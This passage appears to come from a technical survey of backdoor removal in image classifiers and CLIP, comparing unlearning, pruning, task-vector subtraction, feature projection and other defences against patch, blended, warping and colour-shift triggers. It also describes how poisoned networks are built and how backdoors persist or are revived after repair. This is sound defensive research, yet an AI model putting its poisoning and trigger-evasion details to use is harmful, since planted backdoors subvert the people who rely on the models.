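| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, backdoored networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
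|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The fidelity figures appear to be averages over backdoored and clean networks. If the networks were close to perfect before the repair, rejection scored about $0.80\times0.84=0.67$ on the backdoored ones and 0.91 on the clean ones, which average 0.79. The score for backdoored networks alone was therefore probably well below the published figure.

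PSMA adds a separate network that compares the classifier's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on up to 300 reference images. The network then rejects the picture or corrects the activity. This is also not a form of unlearning, because the classifier's own weights still contain the backdoor. Anyone who copies the classifier without PSMA copies the backdoor too.

These results do not distinguish polygon triggers from filter triggers. PSMA was trained on 288 networks, half of them with patch triggers, so its high score is at best evidence about local triggers. Knowledge distillation, in which a smaller network learns to copy a larger one, also worked in the programme. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes Reese as calling it "pretty reliable" for removing some of the triggers. It is unclear whether those included filters. The final report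 calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### Forgetting everything, then relearning the task

One of the TrojAI teams developed SEAM, a removal method that needs neither the trigger nor any triggered images (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Selective Amnesia*). It uses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill abruptly when it learns a new one.

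SEAM gives each image in a small clean set a random wrong label. It trains the network on these images, drawing new wrong labels for every pass, until accuracy on them falls below a threshold, which is 20% for ten classes. By then the network has largely lost its ability to do its ordinary task and, if the method works, the backdoor too. SEAM then trains the network on a different set of clean images with correct labels until accuracy reaches 97% of its original value.

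Zhu and colleagues tested the forgetting step on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92% and a polygon backdoor with an ASR of 99%. They trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images (without the polygon) and varied how many had wrong labels. As that number rose from 100 to 1,000, accuracy and the ASR both fell almost to zero, with the ASR falling slightly faster.

#### Why the trigger may not be needed

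Zhu and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation to the network. Write $\phi(x)$ for the gradient of the network's output on image $x$ with respect to its weights. Training on images $X$ with labels $y$ then changes the output for any image $x$ by about

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\phi(x)\,\phi(X)^{\top}\big[\phi(X)\phi(X)^{\top}+\lambda I\big]^{-1}\big(y-f_{\theta_0}(X)\big)$$

The last factor, called the residual, is the gap between the labels and the network's current predictions. The product $\phi(x)\phi(X)^\top$ measures how similarly the network treats $x$ and the training images, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

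Fine-tuning on correct labels has little effect because the residual is small. If a two-class network assigns 99% probability to the correct class, the residual is $(0.01,-0.01)$ with the correct label and $(-0.99,0.99)$ with the wrong one, which is 99 times as long. The wrong label therefore changes the network much more, and some of that change carries over to triggered images because they mostly resemble clean ones.

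The similarity factor is meant to keep the backdoor from returning during recovery. Clean test images closely resemble the recovery images, so the network regains its normal performance on them. Triggered images resemble the recovery images less, so the network should not regain its response to the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible with a given set of images, but their argument does not quite establish this. If the network is confident, every wrong label gives a residual of about the same length, so length alone doesn't show that random labels cause more forgetting than, say, always using the next class. The effect on a triggered image also depends on the residual's direction, and changes from different training images can cancel out.

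The linear approximation has another problem. If both steps used the same images and fitted their labels exactly, with $\lambda$ close to zero, the forgetting step would change the weights in proportion to $y_{\text{wrong}}-f_{\theta_0}(X)$ and the recovery step in proportion to $y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{wrong}}$. The wrong labels cancel in the sum, leaving exactly the change that plain fine-tuning would have made. SEAM uses different images in the two steps, but much of its advantage probably comes from effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

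Zhu and colleagues compared a VGG-16 network before and after forgetting, and found that the layers near the input had changed little while those near the output had changed a lot. This suggests that recovery can reuse the early layers, which extract general features, and rebuild the later ones from clean images alone. It would also explain why recovery is fast.

#### Results on polygons and filters

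Zhu and colleagues also report a fidelity, but define it differently from TrojAI:

$$F_{\text{SEAM}}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

Under this version, a network whose backdoor was weak to begin with scores above zero without any repair. For example, an unrepaired network with 90% accuracy and an ASR of 60% scores 33%, whereas it scores zero under TrojAI's formula. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

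The team tested SEAM on about 3,200 networks from TrojAI's third and fourth sets, using clean images equal to 0.1% of each network's training data. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, which switches off rarely used units and then fine-tunes, were given the same amount of data.

| Method | Fidelity, third set | Fidelity, fourth set | Average time, third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 53.42% | 54.15% | 5,218 seconds |
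| Fine-pruning | 71.33% | 72.81% | 2,107 seconds |
| SEAM | 89.84% | 88.75% | 39 seconds |

If accuracy did not rise above its original level, a fidelity of 89.84% means the average ASR after SEAM was at most about 10%. But the averages combine polygons and filters. If half the backdoored networks had each kind of trigger, a fidelity of 98% on polygons and 82% on filters would give almost the same average, and so would the reverse. NIST's records list the trigger in every network, so splitting the results by trigger type would need no new training.

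The team's CIFAR-10 experiments come closer to comparing a local trigger with a global one. One attack added a faint reflection of another picture, as if the photograph had been taken through glass, and the other added a black and white tile of four by four pixels. The defender had more clean data for recovery here, equal to 10% of the training set. Across four network designs, SEAM reduced the ASR from about 100% to between 1.2% and 2.2% for the reflection, and to between 2.3% and 3.7% for the tile.

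The whole-image trigger was no harder to remove, and in all four designs it ended slightly lower. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, because the attacker planted the reflection by poisoning the data but built the tile's backdoor as a small separate network and attached it to the classifier. A reflection adds shapes as well as colour, so the result may not apply to a colour filter.

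#### Where SEAM leaves something behind

SEAM did worse against an attack designed to make triggered and clean images produce similar activations in the network's later layers, reducing the ASR only from about 98% to 22%. This fits the similarity explanation, since recovery on clean images should revive more of the backdoor when the activations are similar. A colour filter might resist removal in the same way if the network detects it with features that it also needs for ordinary colours, but we can't tell from the pooled TrojAI scores whether this happens.

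The recovery images used by SEAM have to be clean. One triggered image among them lowered fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and 50 triggered images, or 1% of the recovery set, lowered it to 65%. Undetected poisoned images are therefore as much of a problem for SEAM as for relabelling and gradient ascent.

Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM disables a backdoor without removing every trace of it, because the early layers remain largely intact. An attacker could revive the backdoor by poisoning more than 4% of the data in a later round of fine-tuning.

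### The colour of a small trigger

*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) tested local colour more directly in a small experiment. Its removal method, like BaEraser, learns a range of possible triggers before training the network against them. Most of the tests used black and white triggers, which look out of place in a photograph. To check whether this mattered, the researchers generated ten triggers with random colours and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After removal, the average ASR was about 2%, compared with about 4% for the black and white triggers.

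A two-point gap between separate batches of triggers is too small to show that coloured triggers are easier to remove, but the result does count against the idea that black and white triggers make the test unrealistically easy. The team argues that difficulty depends on how far triggered images lie from normal ones in the network's internal features, so the colour should matter little as long as the trigger stands out. That may not hold for a colour that blends into the picture. Herath and colleagues found that colours close to the target class made attacks more successful, but they did not test whether those backdoors were harder to unlearn.

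Changing the colours of every input image is no substitute for removing the backdoor, at least when the trigger is a blended pattern. In an appendix to their 2020 study of altered triggers, Li and colleagues shifted the hue, contrast or saturation of test images, and the ASR stayed at 100%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% with the mildest hue shift to 86.9% with the strongest.

### Uniform colour shifts

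The purest colour trigger adds the same amount to every pixel. Jiang and colleagues, whose colour trigger escaped detection by Neural Cleanse, define it as

$$p_i'=p_i+t,\qquad t=(t_1,t_2,t_3)$$

where $p_i$ holds the three colour values of pixel $i$ and $t$ is the same for the whole image. They searched for a shift that a partly trained network learned easily but that still looked natural. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the ASR was 97.55%.

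They ran the same three defences against this trigger, an Instagram filter, and a BadNets patch. DeepSweep fine-tunes the network on altered images for five passes and also alters the test images. The other two change only the test images: one shrinks and pads them, and the other applies JPEG compression. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | Shrinking and padding | JPEG compression |
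|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Instagram filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Uniform colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

Changing the input fails against a uniform shift because most of the shift remains. Shrinking a 32-by-32 image by two pixels and padding it with black replaces about 12% of its area, and the rest keeps the same shift. JPEG compression discards mostly fine detail, and a constant shift has none. A Boston University team used blurring in TrojAI's image removal round, but this should also fail against a uniform shift. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and if every neighbour has shifted by $t$, the average has also shifted by $t$.

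Compression nearly disabled the filter but hardly affected the uniform shift, although both recolour the whole picture. "Global colour" is therefore too broad a category for predicting how a defence will perform. Jiang and colleagues attribute the shift's robustness to their search, since the filter was fixed in advance. That may be part of the reason, but the search selected triggers that were easy to learn and looked natural, and did not test them against compression.

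Only DeepSweep and fine-pruning change the network's weights, so only they test removal. DeepSweep left a much higher ASR for the colour shift than for the patch, although its changes to the test images may account for part of the gap. In the fine-pruning test, Jiang and colleagues switched off units in the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by more than eight points. The ASR stayed above clean accuracy throughout. This kind of pruning relies on the backdoor depending on units that clean images seldom use. To explain why another defence failed, Jiang and colleagues argue that a colour shift affects most of the network's units. If so, there may be no small group of units to switch off. They give no pruning curve for a patch, so the test doesn't show that a patch would have been easier to prune.

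They also tried two defences aimed at colour. The first added a random colour shift of up to 0.1 in each component to every test image. Over 50 trials, the ASR sometimes fell sharply and sometimes rose. The shift helped only when it was roughly opposite to $t$ and cancelled it. The second defence varied hue and saturation by up to 30% while the network was training on the poisoned data. The ASR was then 91% for the main version of the trigger, and between 82% and 97% for versions defined in other colour systems. This defence was meant to prevent the backdoor, but the network still learned it because the false labels remained in the data. Training a finished network on colour-shifted clean images with their correct labels would test removal better.

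*Kaleidoscope*, another attack that uses colour filters, reportedly withstands three defences. Spectral signatures looks for poisoned training images, STRIP for triggered inputs and MNTD for backdoored networks. None of them uses unlearning, so these results don't show whether unlearning would remove the backdoor.

A uniform shift may be easy to unlearn for a defender who suspects one. It has only three numbers to find, while Neural Cleanse has to find 4,096 for a CIFAR-10 image (1,024 for the mask and 3,072 for the pattern). Trying every value from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01 for each of the three numbers takes $21^3=9{,}261$ combinations, each tested on a few clean images, and one run would cover all the target classes. The defender would have to repeat the search for each colour system the attacker might have used. They could then add the recovered shift to clean images and train the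 network on them with their correct labels.

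## Subtracting the backdoor from weights or internal features

A uniform colour shift adds a single vector to every pixel. Several recent methods look for something equally simple inside the trained network, a direction in the weights or features that carries the backdoor and that the defender can remove. Features are the numbers the network's layers compute for each picture. Pruning and dampening act on individual units or weights, whereas a direction can combine small parts of thousands of them.

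### Subtracting a weight change

TBAR, the method proposed in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, uses "task vectors", an idea from model editing. A task vector is a network's weights after fine-tuning on a new task minus its weights before. Adding this vector to a network's weights tends to make the network better at the task, and subtracting it makes the network worse at it.

TBAR treats the backdoor as a task. The defender takes the poisoned weights $\theta_b$ and trains them further on triggered images that carry the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. If the resulting weights are $\theta_{b+t}$, the repair is

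$$\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to go in the opposite direction. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines the backdoor more directly, as the poisoned weights minus the weights of the same network fine-tuned without poison. Subtracting that difference would restore the clean network exactly, but a defender who had the clean network wouldn't need to. TBAR has to estimate the difference from the poisoned network alone.

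The method is closely related to gradient ascent. If the extra training were one plain gradient step of size $\eta$, $\hat\tau$ would equal $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, and subtracting it would be a step of ascent. With longer training the two methods differ, because ascent recalculates its direction at every step, whereas TBAR fixes the direction while the backdoor is intact. Only the scale $\alpha$ is then left to choose, and the team compares a range of values on a small validation set. For a warping trigger, a scale 10% above or below the best one changed clean accuracy by less than half a point and hardly affected the ASR.

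The first experiments used CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuned as a classifier on three datasets with 3% of the training images poisoned. The defender had 2,000 triggered images. The three triggers were a 16-by-16-pixel patch of random noise at a random position in each image, noise blended over the whole image at 20% opacity, and a slight warping of the image. Before removal, the ASR was between 91% and 100%. The table shows the ASR afterwards and, in brackets, the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

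| Dataset | Noise patch | Noise over the whole image | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 1.25% (−3.8) | 0.00% (−1.4) | 0.00% (−1.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% (−3.2) | 0.18% (−3.5) | 0.04% (−1.1) |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.96% (−3.4) | 0.00% (−1.4) | 0.00% (−1.9) |

Some of these ASRs are suspiciously low. The target class on CIFAR-100 was "orange". A network with 86% accuracy, no backdoor and evenly spread errors would label about 0.15% of triggered images from other classes as oranges, but the patch's ASR after subtraction was only 0.02%. Subtraction may have made the network less likely to predict "orange" for any image, including real oranges. The team doesn't report accuracy on clean oranges or on triggered images, so trigger shifting is also possible.

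The patch was slightly harder to remove than the whole-image triggers on two of the three datasets. The difference was larger on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, where removing the patch lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and left an ASR of 3% to 5%. Removing the other triggers from ConvNeXt lowered accuracy by less than 4 points and left an ASR near zero. If local triggers were easier to isolate, one would expect the opposite result. However, the patch moved from image to image while the noise always covered the whole image, which may have caused the difference.

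A vector can also work on a network other than the one it came from. The team took vectors from the ImageNet networks and subtracted them from the CIFAR-100 and SUN397 networks with the same triggers. The ASR fell to about 5% or less in every case, even on SUN397, where the target class was different. But accuracy fell by 12 points for the blended noise on SUN397. All these networks had started from the same CLIP weights, which probably helped the vectors transfer.

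#### Using a reconstructed trigger

The team also poisoned the whole of CLIP, using 500,000 captioned pictures, of which 1,500 carried a trigger and a caption containing "banana". With 1,500 triggered examples, TBAR brought the ASR for the same three triggers below 0.4% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by between one and two and a half points. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 10 points. Removing the patch backdoor with CleanCLIP also damaged unrelated knowledge, lowering CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64% to 48%, whereas TBAR left it unchanged.

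For a defender without triggered images, the team used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes all images produce similar features. The defender stamps this reconstructed trigger on clean images, sees which class CLIP assigns them to, and runs TBAR with that class as the label. Choosing $\alpha$ is harder here because the defender can measure the ASR of only the reconstructed trigger. The team noticed that the real trigger kept weakening after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so they kept raising $\alpha$, typically for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy fell below 90% of its original value for the smaller CLIP model or 98% for the larger one.

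| Model and trigger | ASR, TBAR with true trigger | ASR, TBAR with reconstruction | ASR, gradient ascent with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, patch | 0.38% | 0.33% | 8.30% |
| Smaller, whole-image noise | 0.09% | 0.90% | 76.40% |
| Smaller, warping | 0.05% | 0.64% | 35.67% |
| Larger, patch | 0.14% | 15.28% | 49.32% |
| Larger, whole-image noise | 0.19% | 1.20% | 99.93% |
| Larger, warping | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

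The reconstructed noise and warping triggers were small patterns that looked nothing like the originals, but the weight changes they produced still removed the backdoors. So the defender's trigger doesn't have to resemble the attacker's, as long as it activates the same behaviour. On the smaller model, removing the noise backdoor this way reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 55.6%, close to the limit. The 15% left by the patch on the larger model may be due to stopping too soon, since accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point.

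Two other attacks were harder to handle. DECREE could not detect BadCLIP, which uses a patch optimised for CLIP, so there was nothing to subtract. The other attack used a sine wave over the whole image as its trigger. The reconstructed trigger made the backdoored CLIP answer "television", but it did the same to a clean CLIP. The team found the true target by comparing the two models' outputs to see which class had gained most. The ASR was then 5.4% after TBAR and 3.0% after gradient ascent.

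Relabelling can also use reconstructed triggers on CLIP. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) added the reconstructed trigger to clean images, kept their correct labels and fine-tuned on them, which brought the ASR below 10%. That work used versions of CLIP adapted through learned prompts, so its results don't show which method is better.

### Projecting the trigger out of the features

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and edits the features that reach the last layer. Before proposing a method, Yu tests the obvious edit of finding the direction in which the trigger moves the features and deleting that direction.

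Suppose the defender has clean images and a triggered copy of each. Put their features in the rows of two matrices, $H_c$ and $H_t$, and subtract:

$$D=H_t-H_c$$

Each row of $D$ is the change that the trigger causes in one image. The unit vector $u$ that captures the most of these changes is the one that maximises $\lVert Du\rVert_2^2$, known as the leading right singular vector of $D$. Projection removes the part of each feature vector $h$ that lies along $u$:

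$$Ph=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

If the trigger adds $cu$ to an image's features, then $P(h+cu)=Ph$, because $P$ removes any component along $u$. The last layer therefore receives the same input for the triggered image and its clean copy.

In a toy example, a network has two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and scores airplane as $h_1+1$ and cat as $h_2$. A clean cat image has features $(1,3)$, so airplane scores 2 and cat scores 3. The trigger adds the same $(4,0)$ to the features of every image it is placed on. This moves the cat image to $(5,3)$, and the network predicts airplane, with a score of 6 against 3. The trigger direction is $u=(1,0)$. Projecting it out leaves $(0,3)$, and the network predicts cat again, with a score of 3 against 1.

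A trigger can also have a less regular effect. Suppose it still adds 4 to the first feature of every image, but also changes the second feature by an amount that varies between images. If these amounts average zero and are all smaller than 4, the leading direction is still $(1,0)$. If our cat loses 2.5 from its second feature, it ends up at $(5,0.5)$. Projection gives $(0,0.5)$, and airplane wins by 1 to 0.5. The defender removed the right direction completely, but this did not restore the cat's own features.

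A shared direction suits a trigger that affects every image in much the same way. The change the trigger causes for image $i$ can be written as $d_i=r+e_i$, where $r$ is common to all images and $e_i$ is specific to image $i$. Subtracting $r$ leaves $e_i$ behind, so it undoes the change only if $e_i$ is small. When a trigger varies with the image, $e_i$ is likely to be larger, and no single direction can cancel it for every image.

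#### When projection fails

Yu tested projection on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered images per network. Projection cut the ASR of a 5-by-5-pixel patch from 98% to 14%. The ASRs of the other triggers started close to 100% and fell to 68% for warping, 89% for a blended pattern and 94% for a sine wave. Yu also tried removing up to 256 directions, but removing one gave the best balance of ASR and accuracy for every trigger.

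To explain the failures, Yu defines three quantities for a triggered image. The margin $m$ is the target class's lead over the next class before projection, $\delta_t$ is how far projection lowers the target score, and $\delta_o$ is how far it raises the best score among the other classes. The image escapes the target class if

$$m-(\delta_t+\delta_o)<0$$

In the example, projection lowers the airplane score by 5 for both triggers and leaves the cat score unchanged. The steady trigger gives $3-5=-2$ and the irregular one $5.5-5=0.5$. Across twelve networks, Yu found a correlation of −0.98 between this quantity and the share of images that escaped. A strong correlation is to be expected, because the left-hand side is the target's lead after projection. A defender can use the formula to check whether projection worked, but it doesn't explain why some triggers leave the target ahead.

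In Yu's other measurements, projection lowered overall clean accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so most clean images kept their labels. If the sine wave had moved images only along $u$, their triggered copies would have kept those labels too. The ASR was 94%, so the wave must have changed most images in other directions as well. A trigger whose pixels are the same every time may therefore affect different images differently inside the network.

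This may be because the trigger changes each class's features differently. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues found that, in the later layers of their networks, the trigger moved each class roughly along the line from its own average features to those of the target class. If the target is airplane, triggered cat and dog images both gain airplane features, but the cat loses cat features and the dog loses dog features. Deleting the shared airplane features may not restore the ones each image lost.

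Their own repair therefore uses a separate direction for each class, and penalises movement along it during fine-tuning on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after the repair was below 7% for six kinds of trigger, including one that changes with each image. In a test on faces with real objects as triggers, the repair reduced the ASR for sunglasses from 86% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 72%. On TinyImageNet, the ASR was still 14% to 21% after the repair.

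#### Removing the direction from every layer

Projection does much better when it acts throughout the network. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, took the average difference between triggered and clean features, a direction that Abad and colleagues also use to test repaired models. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. The team removed the unit direction $\hat r$ from every weight matrix that writes to this total:

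$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$$

After this edit, none of these matrices can add anything along $\hat r$. Across 33 networks, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy hardly changed, at 82.0%. ASR ended below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 2.1% to 64.7%, so the edit mostly restored the right labels. The team attributes at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger distorting the images.

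This success included triggers that vary with the image, which seems to contradict the argument for a steady effect. The team's layer-by-layer tests suggest an explanation. For triggers with a constant pattern, adding the average difference to all of a clean image's features in an early layer was enough to activate the backdoor. For image-dependent and warping triggers, this worked less well in early layers than in later ones, where the network had apparently turned the varied changes into a common signal. Karayalçin and colleagues could remove that signal before the last layer, whereas Yu edited the features after the network had already replaced many of the cat's features with those of an airplane. The architectures also differ, so this explanation needs a test on the same networks.

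In both experiments, the researchers had the true trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues present their method as a way to study backdoors and say that a real defender would have to reconstruct the trigger first to use it.

### Replacing suspicious features

After the failure of projection, Yu proposes to detect triggered images and replace their features. The method, InstantForget, uses 2,000 clean images to estimate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of ordinary features. It then scores each new image by

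$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

which measures distance from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. A separate set of clean images fixes a threshold that a tenth of them exceed. When a new image exceeds it, InstantForget replaces its features with the average features of clean images outside the target class. The defender must therefore know the target class. Yu also used triggered images once, in choosing the method's settings.

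The attack success rate fell to 0.7% for the patch, to zero for the blended pattern and the sine wave, and to 28% for warping. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

But InstantForget gives every image above the threshold the same replacement features and therefore the same label, so the low ASRs don't mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly. When Yu replaced the features of all test images, accuracy was 9.8%, about what a network would score by giving every image the same label. InstantForget thus causes trigger shifting by design. It would be more useful for rejecting suspicious images than for repairing the network.

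Its success also depends on the alarm, which missed most triggered images on two of eight network designs. The average ASR stayed at 89% on VGG16-BN and 72% on EfficientNet-B0. Yu also simulated an attacker who trained the network to keep triggered features near the clean average. The alarm caught 97% of triggered images, but the ASR was still 99.6%, presumably because the replacement features now produced the target label. A defender could check for this by passing those features through the last layer before using the method.

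### Reconstructing the change from clean images

A defender who has neither the trigger nor triggered images can still estimate what the trigger does to the features. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, assume that the trigger causes a small change in the last layer's input, but one large enough to move any image to the target class. For each class $k$, they look for the smallest shift $s_k$ that has this effect on all the clean images:

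$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and class } j\neq k$$

Here $h_i$ holds the features of image $i$, and $w_j$ the last-layer weights for class $j$. In two dimensions, suppose $w_k-w_j=(1,-1)$ and the clean images have features $(1,3)$ and $(1,5)$. The image at $(1,5)$ is harder to move, because the shift's first component must exceed its second by at least 4. The smallest such shift is $(2,-2)$, which raises the target's feature and lowers the other one. Only the hardest image matters for each competing class, so with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images the 22,500 conditions reduce to nine. A standard solver can then find the smallest shift exactly.

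Like Neural Cleanse, the method next looks for a class whose shift is unusually short. It measures how many standard deviations each shift's length lies from the average. On CIFAR-10, the true target was always between 2.3 and 3 standard deviations below the average, and no other class in the poisoned networks was more than 0.6 below. The team set the cut-off at 3.5 for TinyImageNet, because one class in a clean network was 2.45 below, and at 2 for the other datasets.

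Removal is then a form of relabelling that takes place in the features. The team fine-tunes the network so that each clean image keeps its correct label $y$ both with and without the target's shift $s_p$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\ell(g(h+s_p),y)\big]$$

where $g$ is the last layer and $\beta$ sets the weight of the shifted copies. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR after removal on ResNet-18, starting from at least 97%.

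| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a sunflower picture | 10.9% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Trojan, a small sunflower | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended Hello Kitty, whole image | 1.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Warping | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IAB, different for each image | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Lira, a learned faint pattern | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on the traffic signs and 3.3 on TinyImageNet. The image-dependent trigger almost stopped working on two of the datasets, even though the method uses one shift for all images. Projection needs the shared direction to undo the change in each image. This method only needs the shift to approximate where triggered images end up, because training then moves the boundary of the target class away from that region. This should also help with images whose changes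 differ somewhat from $s_p$.

Iwahana and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than existing ones, but their tables only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM left a slightly lower average ASR and higher accuracy than the new method. On the traffic signs, SAU left an ASR of 0.1%, compared with 2.4% for the new method, but lost about one more point of accuracy. The new method had the best combination of ASR and accuracy on TinyImageNet. The team used the ASR to choose $\beta$ separately for each dataset, which a defender without triggered images couldn't do. They also did not report accuracy on triggered images, although training with correct labels makes trigger shifting less likely.

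The amount of clean data had mixed effects. With 1% of the traffic-sign training set instead of 5%, average accuracy dropped to 70%. But on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate for BadNets rose from 3.5% with 1% of the data to 14.2% with 10%.

The method assumes one target class, since several unusually small shifts might make each other harder to detect. A variant without this assumption uses a random class's shift at each training step. It left average ASRs between 4% and 5%, but lowered accuracy on TinyImageNet by about five more points. The team tested this variant only on networks with a single target class.

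### Knowledge, cost and the form of the trigger

| Method | What the defender needs | Cost | Patches and spread-out triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR | Triggered images, or clean images and a successful reconstruction | A short fine-tuning run and a search for the scale | Patch often slightly harder, but it moved between images |
| InstantForget | Clean images and the target class | No training, but a check on every new image | Blended and sine-wave triggers blocked, warping only partly |
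| Reconstructed feature change | Clean, correctly labelled images | One small optimisation per class and 50 passes of fine-tuning | BadNets hardest on CIFAR-10, Blended slightly harder on traffic signs |

InstantForget takes the least work to set up and is easy to reverse, but like PSMA in the TrojAI tests, it leaves the backdoor in the weights. The other two methods produce a repaired network that needs nothing added. Iwahana's method needs less information than TBAR, because TBAR without the trigger depends on a reconstruction that failed completely for BadCLIP.

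None of the three studies tested a line or a uniform colour shift. Yu tested projection and InstantForget on the same kinds of trigger and the same network design, which allows a comparison that the earlier experiments did not. The sine wave was the hardest trigger to remove by projection but among the easiest for InstantForget to block. It produced features far from those of clean images, which made them easy to detect, but the network had changed them in too many ways for removing one direction to undo.

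## Other inputs that still activate the backdoor after the trigger is forgotten

Nearly every test so far measured the ASR of the attacker's own trigger. A repaired network can pass that test and still keep part of the backdoor. A different change to the image may send it to the target class, or the network may relearn the backdoor from a few poisoned images, much faster than a clean network would learn it. Anyone who can show the network a picture can use the original trigger, but finding a different input that works usually requires access to the weights or many queries. Relearning requires someone to train the network on poisoned images again, which could happen when a company adapts a repaired model with data from the web.

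### The backdoor direction

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad and colleagues looked for other inputs that still activate the backdoor after the trigger is forgotten. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and used ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The four triggers were a 3×3-pixel white square, a Hello Kitty picture blended in at 20% opacity, a slight warping of the image, and Input-Aware, in which a second network generates a new pattern for each image.

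The team's idea is that a trigger matters less for its pixels than for where it moves the features. Let $\mu_c$ be the average features of correctly classified clean images and $\mu_t$ the average for the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is

$$d=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_c}{\lVert\mu_t-\mu_c\rVert_2}$$

They tested this on 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with the white-square backdoor. They left the images unchanged and moved their features along $d$ by increasing fractions of the distance that the trigger moves them. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% at the start to about 90% at six tenths of the distance and nearly 100% at the full distance. Moving the features along $d$ therefore reproduces the trigger's effect without a trigger.

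Abad and colleagues also treat the smooth, S-shaped shift towards the target class as evidence. This is weak evidence, because only one linear layer follows these features in a ResNet-18, so moving them along any straight line changes each class score at a constant rate. Converting the scores to probabilities then gives an S-shaped curve for the class whose score increases fastest. A harder test would compare $d$ with the direction from other classes towards genuine airplanes, the target class here, because moving features in that direction should produce "airplane" in a clean network too. Amula and colleagues found that triggers move images towards the target class's average features, which suggests that the two directions overlap. But Karayalçin and colleagues removed a direction of this kind from vision transformers with hardly any loss of accuracy, so in those networks it was probably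 not just the ordinary direction towards the target class.

### Alternative triggers after three repairs

The search for alternative triggers starts from a clean image and uses the network's gradients to adjust the pixels in ways that raise the probability of the target class and move the features along $d$. Every pixel value stays within a fixed limit of its original, and the limits tested were 8, 16 and 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. Each image gets its own change, so the search does not produce a single pattern that an attacker could print on a sticker. At a limit of 32, the change to a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean norm of about 7, twice that of the four-by-four tile in the earlier calculation.

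The team tested repairs by relabelling, NAD (which trains the network to match a teacher's attention maps) and BAN, a method from 2024. BAN fine-tunes the network on clean images while disturbing its neurons with noise chosen to cause mistakes. Under this noise, backdoor neurons tend to push predictions towards the target class, whereas disturbing ordinary neurons only lowers general accuracy. Training the network to stay correct despite the noise should therefore weaken the backdoor. For NAD, the team used a teacher trained on unpoisoned data. This is a generous assumption, since a defender who had such a teacher could use it in place of the poisoned network.

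The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the ASR of the original trigger, then that of the alternative triggers.

| Trigger | Before repair | After NAD | After BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 97.3%, 99.8% | 8.9%, 63.4% | 11.7%, 80.9% |
| Blended picture | 84.0%, 99.5% | 7.9%, 79.1% | 9.4%, 87.5% |
| Warping | 60.3%, 100.0% | 10.4%, 68.1% | 8.6%, 82.0% |
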